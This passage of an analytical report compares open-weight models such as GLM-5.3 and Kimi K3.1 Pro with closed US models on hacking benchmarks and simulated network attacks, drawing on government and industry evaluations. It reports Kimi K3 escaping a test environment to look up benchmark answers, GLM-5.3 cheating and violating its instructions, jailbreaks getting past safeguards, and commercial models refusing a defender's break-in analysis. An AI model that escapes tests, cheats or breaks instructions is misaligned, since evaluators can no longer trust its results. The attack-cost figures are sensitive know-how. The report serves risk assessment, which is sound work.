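Those results are for a limit of two million tokens per task. With ten million, GPT-5.3 Codex's horizon rose from 3.1 hours to 10.5, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*. At the post-2024 pace, the frontier takes ten months to gain that much. If an open-weight model benefited as much from extra tokens, an attacker could more than make up for a six-month lag by using five times as many. But open-weight models may not benefit as much. GLM-5.2 stalled long before the end of the attack in The Last Ones, even with a limit of 100 million tokens.

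### CAISI's scores for GLM-5.2

CAISI published its assessment of GLM-5.2 in the same month and found the model's hacking skill similar to that of Opus 4.6, as AISI did on its narrow tasks. CAISI tested the model on CTF-Archive, the set of 285 hacking challenges on which V4 Pro had done badly, and on a newer test called ExploitBench.

ExploitBench measures how far a model can turn a known flaw into a working attack. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University built it from 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from websites. The model receives a vulnerable version of V8 and the patch that fixes the flaw, which helps it find the flaw. It then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can.

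The benchmark has 16 flags for different degrees of success. A model earns some for reaching the faulty code and crashing the program, and others for reading and changing the program's memory or taking control of what the program does next. The most serious outcome is arbitrary code execution, which lets an attacker run any code they like. CAISI reports the share of available flags that each model captured.

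| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | no result | 32% |
| GLM-5.2 | 21.4% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1% | 48.4% |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7% | 70.5% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2% | 65.6% |

GLM-5.2 was the best open-weight model here, but GPT-5.5, which came out only two months earlier, scored almost twice as high on both tests. GLM-5.2 also looks slightly weaker than Opus 4.6 on CTF-Archive, where Opus 4.6 scored 46% in an earlier CAISI test. The difference of about seven points could be partly chance, since the standard error on GLM-5.2's score is almost three points. CAISI based its overall comparison on several hacking benchmarks, including older ones.

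Chinese models look stronger in a private test described in dualuse's *chinese models are sometimes better even if distilled*. Models try to rediscover and exploit vulnerabilities that the test's creators had already found, including a way to take over accounts at a large American bank. GLM-5.1, the model before GLM-5.2, did better than Opus 4.6. Outsiders can't check the result, and one test shouldn't outweigh the larger evaluations by AISI and CAISI. But the result suggests that the lag in some kinds of hacking was already very short in the spring of 2026.

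CAISI ran the American models in its capability tests with their external safeguards switched off, to measure the most they could do. The public versions have those safeguards switched on, so a member of the public who wants to write an exploit may get less help from a stronger American model than from GLM-5.2.

### What GLM-5.2 refused to do

How often GLM-5.2 refuses depends heavily on how a request is worded. CAISI gave it 30 requests with an openly malicious or unauthorized purpose, covering activities such as sabotage and evading security software, and it refused most of them. CAISI also tried 30 publicly known jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around refusals. Even the most effective one achieved little and tended to make the answers less detailed.

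On ten ExploitBench tasks, however, GLM-5.2 never refused to continue. In these tasks, a model builds an exploit step by step, with no mention of a victim or a criminal purpose. Professionals routinely do the same work when they test software with its owner's permission. GLM-5.2's training apparently made it respond more to a stated bad intention than to the work itself, and attackers don't have to state their intentions.

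In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models CAISI tested, but less often than other Chinese models. CAISI measured how often the model answered and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were correct, so the results don't show how useful the answers would be to someone trying to develop a weapon.

The nonprofit SaferAI found that GLM-5.2 refused none of its offensive hacking tasks and none of its biology tasks with both peaceful and harmful uses, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI couldn't finish the hacking benchmark on it. SaferAI's result for GLM-5.2 probably differs from CAISI's, which came from 30 malicious requests, because the two organizations framed their requests differently.

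SaferAI also judged GLM-5.2 to be only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 in hacking and biology. The hacking comparison with Opus 4.7 is hard to interpret, because when a model refuses a task, we learn little about whether it could have done it.

Refusals can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, wanted to investigate a break-in, commercial models declined to analyze the attack, so the company turned to GLM-5.2. CAISI points out that all of these tests give only a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model, because anyone running the weights can remove the refusals.

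### Did GLM-5.2 match Mythos?

At the end of June 2026, news outlets reported that China had caught up with Anthropic's most restricted model. *Chinese AI is now on par with Anthropic in terms of cybersecurity* (2026) made a narrower claim in its text than in its headline. It cited security researchers, via the Wall Street Journal, who considered GLM-5.2 level with Mythos "in some bug-finding scenarios" but behind American models in other areas. The researchers also found that, with additional prompting, both GLM-5.2 and Opus 4.8 could match Mythos at finding bugs.

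Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that two security companies, Semgrep and Graphistry, had found GLM-5.2 on a par with leading American models. Semgrep tested the model on finding vulnerabilities, and Graphistry tested it on investigating attacks. In Graphistry's test, GLM-5.2 solved 28 of 59 problems, tying some closed models, but Claude Opus solved 35 when run inside Graphistry's own investigation software. eWeek's *Z.ai’s GLM-5.2 Tests the Limits of Open-Weight Cybersecurity AI* took this as a sign that the software around a model can change the outcome. It concluded that the public results didn't show GLM-5.2 matching Mythos at writing exploits or carrying out whole attacks.

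CAISI's scores, published about a week later, show that it did not. Mythos Preview captured 57.2% of the flags on ExploitBench, against 21.4% for GLM-5.2, and led by 26 points on CTF-Archive. AISI's results support this. It placed GLM-5.2 level with models from February, while Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April, had produced some of the largest jumps in hacking skill AISI had seen. GPT-5.5 was also the second model to complete one of AISI's simulated attacks from start to finish, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*.

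The narrower claim about finding bugs is more plausible, partly because strong models no longer differ much in that skill. CyberGym tests whether a model can find a flaw in a program's source code and confirm it by triggering an error. Z.ai later reported that GLM-5.2 scored 77.2% on this test and Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, scored 83.8%. It reported a much wider gap on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can exploit flaws, with GLM-5.2 at 24.4% and Mythos 5 at 78.0%.

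Specialized software can narrow the gap in bug-finding further. The security company Aisle claimed in June that its system already outperformed Mythos on several tests, according to Axios' *China's AI advances collide with U.S. safety debate*. A defender who finds a flaw can start fixing it, but an attacker still needs an exploit. GLM-5.2 would have given amateurs much less help with writing exploits than Mythos Preview could. Skilled attackers who can write their own would have gained more from GLM-5.2 than amateurs would.

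### How Z.ai trained GLM-5.3

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14, 2026, two months after releasing GLM-5.2. According to the model card, *GLM-5.3*, the two models share the same base, and all the improvement came from post-training, the training done after a model has learned from a large body of text. Z.ai relied heavily on reinforcement learning, in which the model attempted tasks in simulated workspaces, a grader scored the attempts, and the training made successful behavior more likely.

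Z.ai needed more of these workspaces than its staff could build, so it had AI agents build many of them. According to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, the company checked the graders by first requiring each one to establish that the task was solvable. It counted a grader's verdict only if the grader accepted a correct solution and rejected one that was unfinished or left the original problem untouched.

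In the model card, Z.ai calls the new hacking skill "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected. That account is only partly convincing, because Z.ai deliberately trained the model to find vulnerabilities by letting it practice in controlled environments, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* reported. The surprise was mainly in exploitation, where the model became more than twice as good at turning flaws into attacks.

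Z.ai's own results show where the gains were largest. ExploitGym, the third test in the table, has 869 attack-development tasks. Z.ai counted how many each model completed within two hours and within six hours.

| Test | GLM-5.2 | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | 77.2% | 84.5% | 83.8% | 83.6% |
| ExploitBench | 24.4% | 54.4% | 78.0% | 76.5% |
| ExploitGym, two hours | 29 tasks | 105 tasks | 181 tasks | 216 tasks |
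| ExploitGym, six hours | 39 tasks | 130 tasks | 247 tasks | 293 tasks |

The model card lists the Claude scores under Fable 5, but Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen attribute them to Mythos 5. They describe Mythos 5 as a version of Fable 5 that lacks the cybersecurity safeguards and that Anthropic offers only to vetted organizations.

Z.ai's first place on CyberGym means very little, because its model beat Mythos 5 by only 0.7 points, or about ten of the benchmark's 1,507 tasks, in a single run. A second run could easily have reversed the order. On ExploitGym, by contrast, GLM-5.3 completed fewer tasks in six hours than Mythos 5 did in two.

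The ExploitBench score is the most important of these results, but it isn't directly comparable with CAISI's. Z.ai credited the model with every capability it showed on a task across three rounds, which tends to raise the score. GLM-5.2 scored 24.4% in Z.ai's results and 21.4% in CAISI's. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) also gives 24% for the best open-weight model before Kimi K3, so Z.ai's figure for GLM-5.2 seems sound.

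If the same three-point difference applied to GLM-5.3, it would have scored about 51% in CAISI's test, clearly above GPT-5.5 at 40.7% and not far below Mythos Preview at 57.2%. Both models date from April 2026, so GLM-5.3 lagged by about four months on ExploitBench. The adjustment is rough because combining three rounds might help a stronger model more or less than a weaker one.

The four-month lag matches the one AISI had measured for GLM-5.2 on its narrow tasks, but this time the leading models had made a much larger jump. AISI had warned in July that its results couldn't be used to predict whether open-weight models would match that jump. scaling01, using a general index, had expected Chinese models to reach Mythos Preview's level in March 2027. Z.ai got close in exploit-writing seven months before that date, without training a new base model.

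### The staged release

Z.ai held back the weights for about two weeks to finish its safety assessments and strengthen the safeguards. In the meantime, it gave selected security partners access. It also announced a "trusted access" program that would limit the most sensitive hacking functions to verified users. To protect its own service, it added systems that screen risky requests and monitor the model's work, and it trained the model to reject malicious tasks.

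Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety consultancy, told Reuters that he knew of no earlier case in which a Chinese lab had publicly cited safety as the reason for delaying open weights. He saw the delay as evidence that Chinese companies were getting better at managing the risks. That seems right in comparison with GLM-5.2, for which Z.ai had published no safety framework.

But the restrictions could only be temporary. Z.ai acknowledged that once the weights were public, it couldn't control how people modified or used the model. Anthropic, by contrast, kept the weights of Mythos Preview private and gave trusted defenders access to the model through a program called Project Glasswing.

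The value of the delay depends on how much defenders could fix in two weeks. Z.ai reported that GLM-5.3 had found 2,436 vulnerabilities in 269 software projects, some of them around 40 years old, according to SC Media's *Chinese AI model GLM-5.3 shows advanced bug-finding capabilities* (2026). The affected software included the Linux kernel, which runs most of the world's servers. SC Media described 1,097 of the vulnerabilities as medium to high severity, while Axios described more than 1,000 as high or critical. The volunteers who maintain many open-source projects would have struggled to check and repair so many flaws before the weights came out.

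Z.ai argued that openness would help those same volunteers, because companies such as Anthropic were reserving the best defensive tools for a few partners. It launched a program called Open Source Shield to audit selected projects and offer their maintainers access to the model. But three days after the announcement, Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, warned that open-weight models with hacking skills near the frontier would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". Z.ai and OpenAI both have a commercial interest in this dispute.

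### After the weights came out

Z.ai did publish the weights, and they spread quickly. The model's page on Hugging Face showed 410,074 downloads in one month, though one user can download it many times. The page also listed 37 compressed versions, which need less memory to run. According to noze's *GLM-5.3*, the license requires only very large companies to ask for permission and otherwise works much like the MIT license, one of the most permissive in common use.

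The hardware is a bigger obstacle than the license. GLM-5.3 has 753 billion parameters and needs roughly 750 gigabytes of memory even at one byte per parameter, far more than a home computer has. An amateur would probably have to rent a server or use another company's hosted copy, and either could leave a trail. For an organized criminal group or a state, the hardware is a minor expense.

Independent tests mostly supported Z.ai's account of GLM-5.3's abilities. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* that CAISI called it "the most cyber-capable open-weight" model on September 17. Fasano and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also ran their own tests and found that GLM-5.3, like Mythos Preview, was strong at building complete exploits without human help. Abdullahi (2026), in *Anthropic Finds GLM-5.3 Nears Mythos Preview in Exploit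 Tests*, described the two models' results as a near match, which fits the comparison between Z.ai's score and CAISI's.

Anthropic competes with Z.ai and has an interest in portraying open-weight models as dangerous. But its finding that GLM-5.3 had come close to Mythos Preview is more credible than criticism alone would be, because Anthropic also had to concede that a cheaper rival had nearly caught up with a model it had promoted as exceptional. CAISI's assessment and Z.ai's scores also support the finding.

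Anthropic was much more critical of the safeguards. In its simulated tests, simple techniques usually got past GLM-5.3's protections but failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Fasano and colleagues concluded that Z.ai had released the model without meaningful protection against misuse. Z.ai's two weeks of extra work may have improved its hosted service but evidently did little to make the weights safer.

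Irregular's tests suggest that GLM-5.3 had also improved at long attacks. GLM-5.2 had solved none of Irregular's multi-stage scenarios, but Pogorelec (2026) reported in October, in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, that GLM-5.3 had succeeded at some multi-stage attacks. In separate evaluations, GLM-5.3 violated its instructions.

Cheating of this kind makes benchmark scores somewhat less trustworthy, because a model can sometimes answer correctly without having the skill the test is meant to measure. Z.ai tried to prevent it in its own tests by limiting internet access and, on CyberGym, deleting the records of past code changes, which might have revealed the answers. It's unclear how well this worked, but cheating on Z.ai's benchmarks wouldn't explain why Anthropic's separate tests gave broadly similar results.

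*GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* suggested in August that people might be more alarmed than the threat justified, because Kimi K3 had never achieved arbitrary code execution on ExploitBench. That was weak reassurance even then, because GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% on the benchmark in Z.ai's results, compared with 32.2% for Kimi K3.

The four-month lag still doesn't measure how long a particular attacker had to wait. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) distinguishes the lag between release dates from the time an attacker needs to find an adequate substitute by any route, and from the time before an attack. A state that could steal a closed model's weights or build its own model might not have waited at all. An attacker without those options had no legitimate access to Mythos Preview in April and would have had to get around the safeguards on other American models. That attacker gained similar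 exploit-writing ability when GLM-5.3's weights were published, roughly five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

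## Kimi K3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro: reaching an earlier US level in hacking

By August 2026, GLM-5.3 had come close to Mythos Preview at writing exploits. Less evidence exists on whether an open-weight model can match an American one in a whole attack, and most of it concerns two Moonshot AI models, Kimi K3 from July and Kimi K3.1 Pro from October. Kimi K3 was well short of the best American models, but K3.1 Pro broke into simulated company networks about as often as Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model from June.

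### The joint assessment of Kimi K3

Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 on July 16 and planned to publish the weights by July 27. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* appeared on July 23. The two organizations ran only some of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted.

On ExploitBench, which tests how well models exploit known flaws in Chrome's V8 engine, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. All of Kimi K3's points came from the earlier stages of an exploit. It didn't achieve arbitrary code execution on any of the 41 tasks, while the leading American models achieved it on an average of 20. That difference matters more to an attacker than the overall score, because code execution gives control of the target, which a crash usually doesn't.

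A model that succeeded on 7% of such tasks would still fail all 41 about one time in 20, so a score of zero doesn't prove that a model has no ability. But 7% is far below the leading models' 49%, so luck can't explain the gap.

The institutes also ran Kimi K3 on The Last Ones, the 32-step simulated attack on which GLM-5.2 had stalled. On average, Kimi K3 reached step 17, six steps further than GLM-5.2 but well short of the 28.5 steps the most capable American models managed. It completed the attack in one of its ten runs, so the other nine must have averaged about 15 steps. TechInformed notes that the later steps require longer sequences of actions and more specialist knowledge, so a model that stops at step 17 has done less than half of the work.

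Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete The Last Ones, in April, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026). An open-weight model completed the attack about three months later, but much less reliably than the two best closed models, which had succeeded in six and seven of their ten runs each.

UK AISI and CAISI concluded from the one complete run that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own if someone directed it and gave it initial access. A low success rate matters less to a criminal who can try many such companies than to one who wants to break into a particular company.

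Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting any of this. As in CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2, the American models ran with their external safeguards switched off. The Decoder suggested that Kimi K3's exploit scores might be weak because Moonshot had trained it on American models' answers that those safeguards had filtered.

### Irregular's tests of Kimi K3

Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* describes a separate evaluation that the company ran on its own copy of the model. Irregular used the same three kinds of test as for GLM-5.2: short technical tasks, multi-stage attacks (a suite called CyScenarioBench) and research on real software (FrontierCyber).

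Kimi K3 did well on the short tasks, which included forging certificates, exploiting a browser and breaking into several machines in turn. It was especially good at adapting public exploit techniques to turn partial access into a complete attack. It was the first open-weight model to solve a CyScenarioBench challenge in Irregular's tests, which required keeping track of logins and several systems through repeated setbacks. It made progress on FrontierCyber but didn't solve any of the tasks.

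At the end of 2025, every publicly evaluated model had scored 0% on CyScenarioBench. Closed models began to solve challenges in early 2026, so Kimi K3 reached the same point at most about half a year later. However, a first solve is a weak measure of capability. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* gives success rates for two OpenAI models on the same suites.

| Suite | Kimi K3 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
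|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench | first verified solve | 27% | 59% |
| FrontierCyber, easy | no solves | 14% | 63% |
| FrontierCyber, medium | no solves | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | no solves | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | no solves | no solves | no solves |

The difficulty labels don't seem to match how hard the challenges are for these models, since GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the hard challenges than on the easy ones. But both OpenAI models solved some challenges at three of the four levels, while Kimi K3 solved none.

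Irregular thought the remaining gap had less to do with knowledge of hacking than with reliability over long operations. Its GLM-5.2 results had also suggested this. If that is right, a developer could close much of the gap by making a model better at long tasks in general, without teaching it anything new about hacking.

### What Moonshot removed from Kimi K3.1 Pro

Moonshot built its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, largely to perform better on long tasks. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the model is Kimi K3 with much more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of work.

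During that training, Moonshot noticed that the model was getting steadily better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. According to the company's explanation, as summarized in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026), some of the skill came from security material in the general data used in the middle of training, and some came from security tasks in the reinforcement learning. Maier comments that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose. That is hard to reconcile with the security tasks, which trained the model in security whatever the company intended.

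Before the open release, Moonshot removed security-related data from both stages but kept the general programming tasks. The company said it did not want to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier" of hacking ability, according to AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* (2026). A week earlier, China had proposed banning exports of AI technology for generating malware and restricting exports of AI tools for finding vulnerabilities. The draft rules may have influenced Moonshot, but the company gave misuse as its reason.

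A little fine-tuning can often undo a trained refusal, but to add an ability the model never learned, an attacker has to collect suitable data and train a model with 2.8 trillion parameters on it. How much protection this gives depends on how much of the ability the removal took away.

### What the in-house test can show

Moonshot measured the effect with a test it has not published. The tasks use recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel and Node.js, which runs JavaScript on servers. The model gets the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and has three attempts to achieve arbitrary code execution with the software's usual protections switched on.

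A version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released version solved 81%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also gives Moonshot's scores for Kimi K3 and for a rival open-weight model, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash.

Moonshot's announcement doesn't seem to give the number of tasks, but there may have been 21. That is the only total below 42 for which all four scores match a whole number of tasks solved.

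| Model | Score | Tasks solved, if there were 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% | 7 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 17 |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 18 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, with security data | 90.5% | 19 |

If the test did have 21 tasks, the model solved two fewer after the data was removed. Two equally capable models could easily differ by that much. The improvement over Kimi K3 is ten tasks, a difference that would occur by chance less than once in a hundred tests if the two models were equally good. The test therefore gives good evidence that K3.1 Pro is much better at writing exploits than Kimi K3, but only weak evidence that removing the data made any difference.

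Even at face value, the scores show that the removal undid only a small part of the improvement. K3.1 Pro scored 47.7 points higher than Kimi K3, about five-sixths of the 57.2 points it would have gained without the removal. General programming skill probably accounts for much of the remaining improvement, and a company that wants to sell a programming model can't remove that skill. Moonshot reported that K3.1 Pro scored 65.7% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of programming agents, just behind Claude Opus 5.5 at 66.4%.

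K3.1 Pro's 81% is also a poor guide to its results on other tests. Kimi K3 achieved arbitrary code execution on a third of Moonshot's tasks but on none of the 41 in ExploitBench, so Moonshot's tasks must be considerably easier, at least with the hint and three attempts. Changing only the flaws can shift scores just as much. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

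Moonshot also claimed that K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. As Maier notes, outsiders can't check this because the test is private. The comparison with V4.1-Flash supports Moonshot's case a little, because it suggests that K3.1 Pro didn't raise the level of exploit-writing already available in open weights. But that figure also comes from Moonshot, and if the test had 21 tasks, the two models' scores differ by only one task.

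The larger weakness is that the release principle compares a model with the frontier and sets no fixed limit. Under this rule, Moonshot could publish a model with any level of hacking skill once a closed model had reached that level, even if the closed model's developer was still blocking attacks. Moonshot answers that open models help defenders, such as teams checking old software that nobody has reviewed for years, and that capability should spread gradually. Maier considers this a serious argument, but it would be stronger if Moonshot had said what level of skill it would refuse to publish.

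### AISI's three new ranges

Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights came out on November 4. On December 8, Britain's AISI published *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the first detailed outside test of the model's hacking. AISI compared it with Mythos 5, which was no longer Anthropic's best model but had been at the frontier of closed models in June.

AISI ran Claude Mythos 5 and Kimi K3.1 Pro in the same software with Kali Linux, a standard collection of tools for security testers. Faisal (2026) reports in *Open-Weight Kimi K3.1 Pro Matches Claude Mythos 5 in UK Cyber Tests* that AISI cut both off from the internet. This was a sensible precaution, since Kimi K3 had drawn scrutiny in August for escaping a test environment and looking up a benchmark's answers online. AISI switched off Mythos 5's safeguards and used K3.1 Pro as Moonshot sold it.

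The three ranges had better protection than The Last Ones, which has no defensive software.

- **Doing Life** is a small company network that follows basic official security guidance. Every machine has real-time antivirus software, the weaker login methods are off, and the machines sign their traffic cryptographically. The model starts inside the network and has to complete 23 steps.
- **Doing Life Advanced** starts the model outside the network with no login details. Its only way in is a vulnerable website that AISI deliberately exposed. The machines have their security patches, and user accounts have fewer privileges.
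- **Zero Energy** is the hardest range AISI has built. The other two contain a planted route to the goal, but Zero Energy has none, and a security review found no known way in.

| Range | Kimi K3.1 Pro | Claude Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Doing Life | 3 of 10 runs complete, average step 20 of 23 | 2 of 10 runs complete, average step 19 of 23 |
| Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 runs complete | none complete, best run reached step 21 of 23 |
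| Zero Energy | 0 of 12 runs complete | 0 of 12 runs complete |

AISI concluded that both models can attack networks like Doing Life on their own and work around the antivirus software, but that neither can break into a well-secured network with no known weaknesses.

K3.1 Pro didn't refuse any of the tasks, and AISI didn't have to modify it or use a jailbreak. Moonshot's precautions had evidently reduced the model's knowledge without making it refuse. The ranges didn't test exploit development, the skill that Moonshot had measured, so AISI's results neither confirm nor contradict the in-house score. They do show that the model still had considerable ability to carry out attacks despite the data removal.

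### What "comparable" means with ten runs

K3.1 Pro completed one more attack than Mythos 5 on Doing Life and one more on Doing Life Advanced. These differences don't show that it is the better hacker, because two models with the same one-in-four chance of completing a run would finish with different totals in about four out of five such comparisons.

A 95% confidence interval shows which true success rates fit an observed count reasonably well. For three successes in ten runs, the lower limit is the rate p at which three or more successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

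Σ (k = 3 to 10) C(10, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(10 − k) = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.07

The upper limit is the rate at which three or fewer successes would occur only 2.5% of the time:

Σ (k = 0 to 3) C(10, k) · p^k · (1 − p)^(10 − k) = 0.025, which gives p ≈ 0.65

C(10, k) is the number of ways to choose which k of the ten runs succeed. The same method gives the other intervals.

| Model and range | Successes | 95% confidence interval |
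|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, Doing Life | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos 5, Doing Life | 2 of 10 | 3% to 56% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, Doing Life Advanced | 1 of 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| Claude Mythos 5, Doing Life Advanced | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Either model, Zero Energy | 0 of 12 | 0% to 26% |

The two intervals for Doing Life overlap almost completely. A similar interval for the difference between the models runs from about 26 points in favor of Mythos 5 to about 44 points in favor of K3.1 Pro. Mythos 5 had two successes, so K3.1 Pro would have needed eight for the difference to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level (Fisher's exact test).

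"Comparable" therefore means that AISI found no clear difference, but its test could have missed quite a large one. Faisal reports that AISI says it can't rule out modest differences. The average number of steps is better evidence of similarity than the success counts, because a run that fails at step 21 counts for more than one that fails at step 5. The averages on Doing Life were only one step apart, and AISI also found similar average progress on Doing Life Advanced.

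### The cost of a successful attack

K3.1 Pro's successful runs cost an average of about $42, according to Data Governance Signal's *UK AI Security Institute finds open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro matches Claude Mythos*. AISI gave no comparable figure for Mythos 5.

Each run could use up to 200 million tokens. Willison lists Moonshot's prices as $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, so $42 would buy at most 21 million tokens at those rates. The successful runs must either have used far fewer tokens than the limit or have relied heavily on repeated input, which providers usually discount.

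An attacker also has to pay for the runs that fail. At three successes in ten, there are an average of 2.3 failures for each success. If a failed run costs as much as a successful one, breaking into a network like Doing Life costs about $140. Because the success rate is uncertain, the figure could be anywhere from about $64 to $630. Failed runs may well cost more than successful ones, because some continue until the tokens run out. Even several times the highest figure would be a small expense for a criminal group.

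These prices are for a hosted service. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi-K3.1-Pro*, the published model has 2.8 trillion parameters at 8-bit precision. Running it privately therefore takes about 2.8 terabytes of memory, nearly four times as much as GLM-5.3 needs.

### The models that solved Zero Energy

A week before the Kimi results, AISI reported that two OpenAI models had broken into Zero Energy. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model that AISI used as a control, failed every time.

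Twelve runs are enough to establish a difference this large. The 95% confidence interval for GPT-6.2 Astra is 74% to 100%, while the upper limit for K3.1 Pro is 26%.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and used an estimated $50 of computing. It also notes that a setup error gave the model a head start. This makes the result somewhat less impressive, but if GPT-5.6 Sol had the same head start, that was not enough for the weaker model to succeed.

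AISI tested the OpenAI models with their hacking safeguards off, so K3.1 Pro may still be the more useful hacking model for members of the public.

A Chinese model can match an American one at programming and still be clearly behind it at hacking. K3.1 Pro beat GPT-6 Astra on general tests, by 55 points to 53 on the Artificial Analysis index and by 65.7% to 58.2% on Terminal-Bench in Moonshot's results. Yet GPT-6 Astra broke into Zero Energy in every completed run, and K3.1 Pro never did. Moonshot's data removal may have contributed to this gap, or OpenAI may have trained its model more heavily on security work.

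### A steady lag and a higher level

AISI puts K3.1 Pro about four and a half months behind Mythos 5, counting from June to the start of paid access in October, or almost five months counting to the publication of the weights. In July, AISI estimated a lag of four to seven months, and it now says the gap has "broadly held".

| Open-weight model | Released | Similar closed model | Lag | Type of test |
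|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | 4 months | narrow tasks |
| GLM-5.2 | June 2026 | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | almost 7 months | range |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | October 2026 | Claude Mythos 5, June 2026 | about 4½ months | ranges |

On ranges alone, the lag has fallen from almost seven months to four and a half. That could be real progress, but the two models were tested on different ranges. The match with Mythos 5 is also only approximate. Epoch AI found that Mythos 5 improved only modestly on Mythos Preview in hacking benchmarks, and ten runs may not be enough to tell such similar models apart. If K3.1 Pro is closer to Mythos Preview, which dates from April, the lag is more than six months. AISI's cautious wording therefore seems right.

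A steady lag also means that open-weight models repeat the closed models' jumps a few months later. Between February and June 2026, closed models made some of the largest jumps in hacking skill that AISI had measured. Open-weight models made a similar jump between June and October.

In June, the best open-weight hacking model typically stalled a third of the way through an attack on a network with no defensive software. By October, an open-weight model could sometimes complete an attack on a network with antivirus software on every machine.

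Closed frontier models have also improved. When K3.1 Pro came out, GPT-6 Astra was already available and could break into a network that K3.1 Pro couldn't. Measured by the lag alone, little had changed since July.

### No one was defending the networks

None of the three ranges had people or automated systems responding to attacks, and models faced no penalty for setting off alerts. The networks also had no cloud services, which most real companies use. AISI says the results don't necessarily show that a model could compromise a well-defended network (Martin, 2026, *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find*).

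Active defenders could stop most attacks even if they rarely noticed any single step. Suppose each of the 23 steps in Doing Life had a 5% chance of raising an alert that someone acted on in time. Only 31% of attacks would get through every step unnoticed, so K3.1 Pro's three successes in ten would fall to about one in ten. With a 10% chance at each step, it would succeed less than 3% of the time. These figures assume the model makes no effort to hide. An attacker could instruct it to work quietly, and AISI's tests don't show how well it would do that.

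The ranges are more realistic for the many small organizations that have nobody watching their networks at night or at weekends. The results for Doing Life are worrying because its network already followed basic guidance. Basic protection isn't enough on its own, but it still helps, since K3.1 Pro succeeded less often when the machines were patched and it had to start from outside.

### The National Cyber Security Centre's forecast

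AISI cites a forecast from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government agency that advises organizations on defending their networks. The NCSC says the capabilities of today's most advanced closed models are "likely to become available in open weight models in 2027".

The recent lag supports this. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November 2026. With a lag of four to seven months, an open-weight model of similar hacking skill would arrive between mid-March and mid-June 2027, so the NCSC's forecast allows for a considerably longer delay. GPT-6 Astra, an older model, also broke into Zero Energy, so the date could be slightly earlier.

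The forecast could still be wrong if the strongest Chinese developers stopped publishing their best weights, as Alibaba did with Qwen4-Max, or if the latest American jump proved harder to repeat than the one in the spring. Moonshot's release principle wouldn't prevent the forecast from coming true. By mid-2027, closed models will have been able to break into Zero Energy for more than half a year, so an open-weight model that did the same would no longer extend the absolute frontier.

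The NCSC has told organizations to reassess their resilience now, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). If the lag holds, they have until about spring to do it.

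## Kimi K2.5 and DeepSeek-R1: knowledge useful for biological weapons

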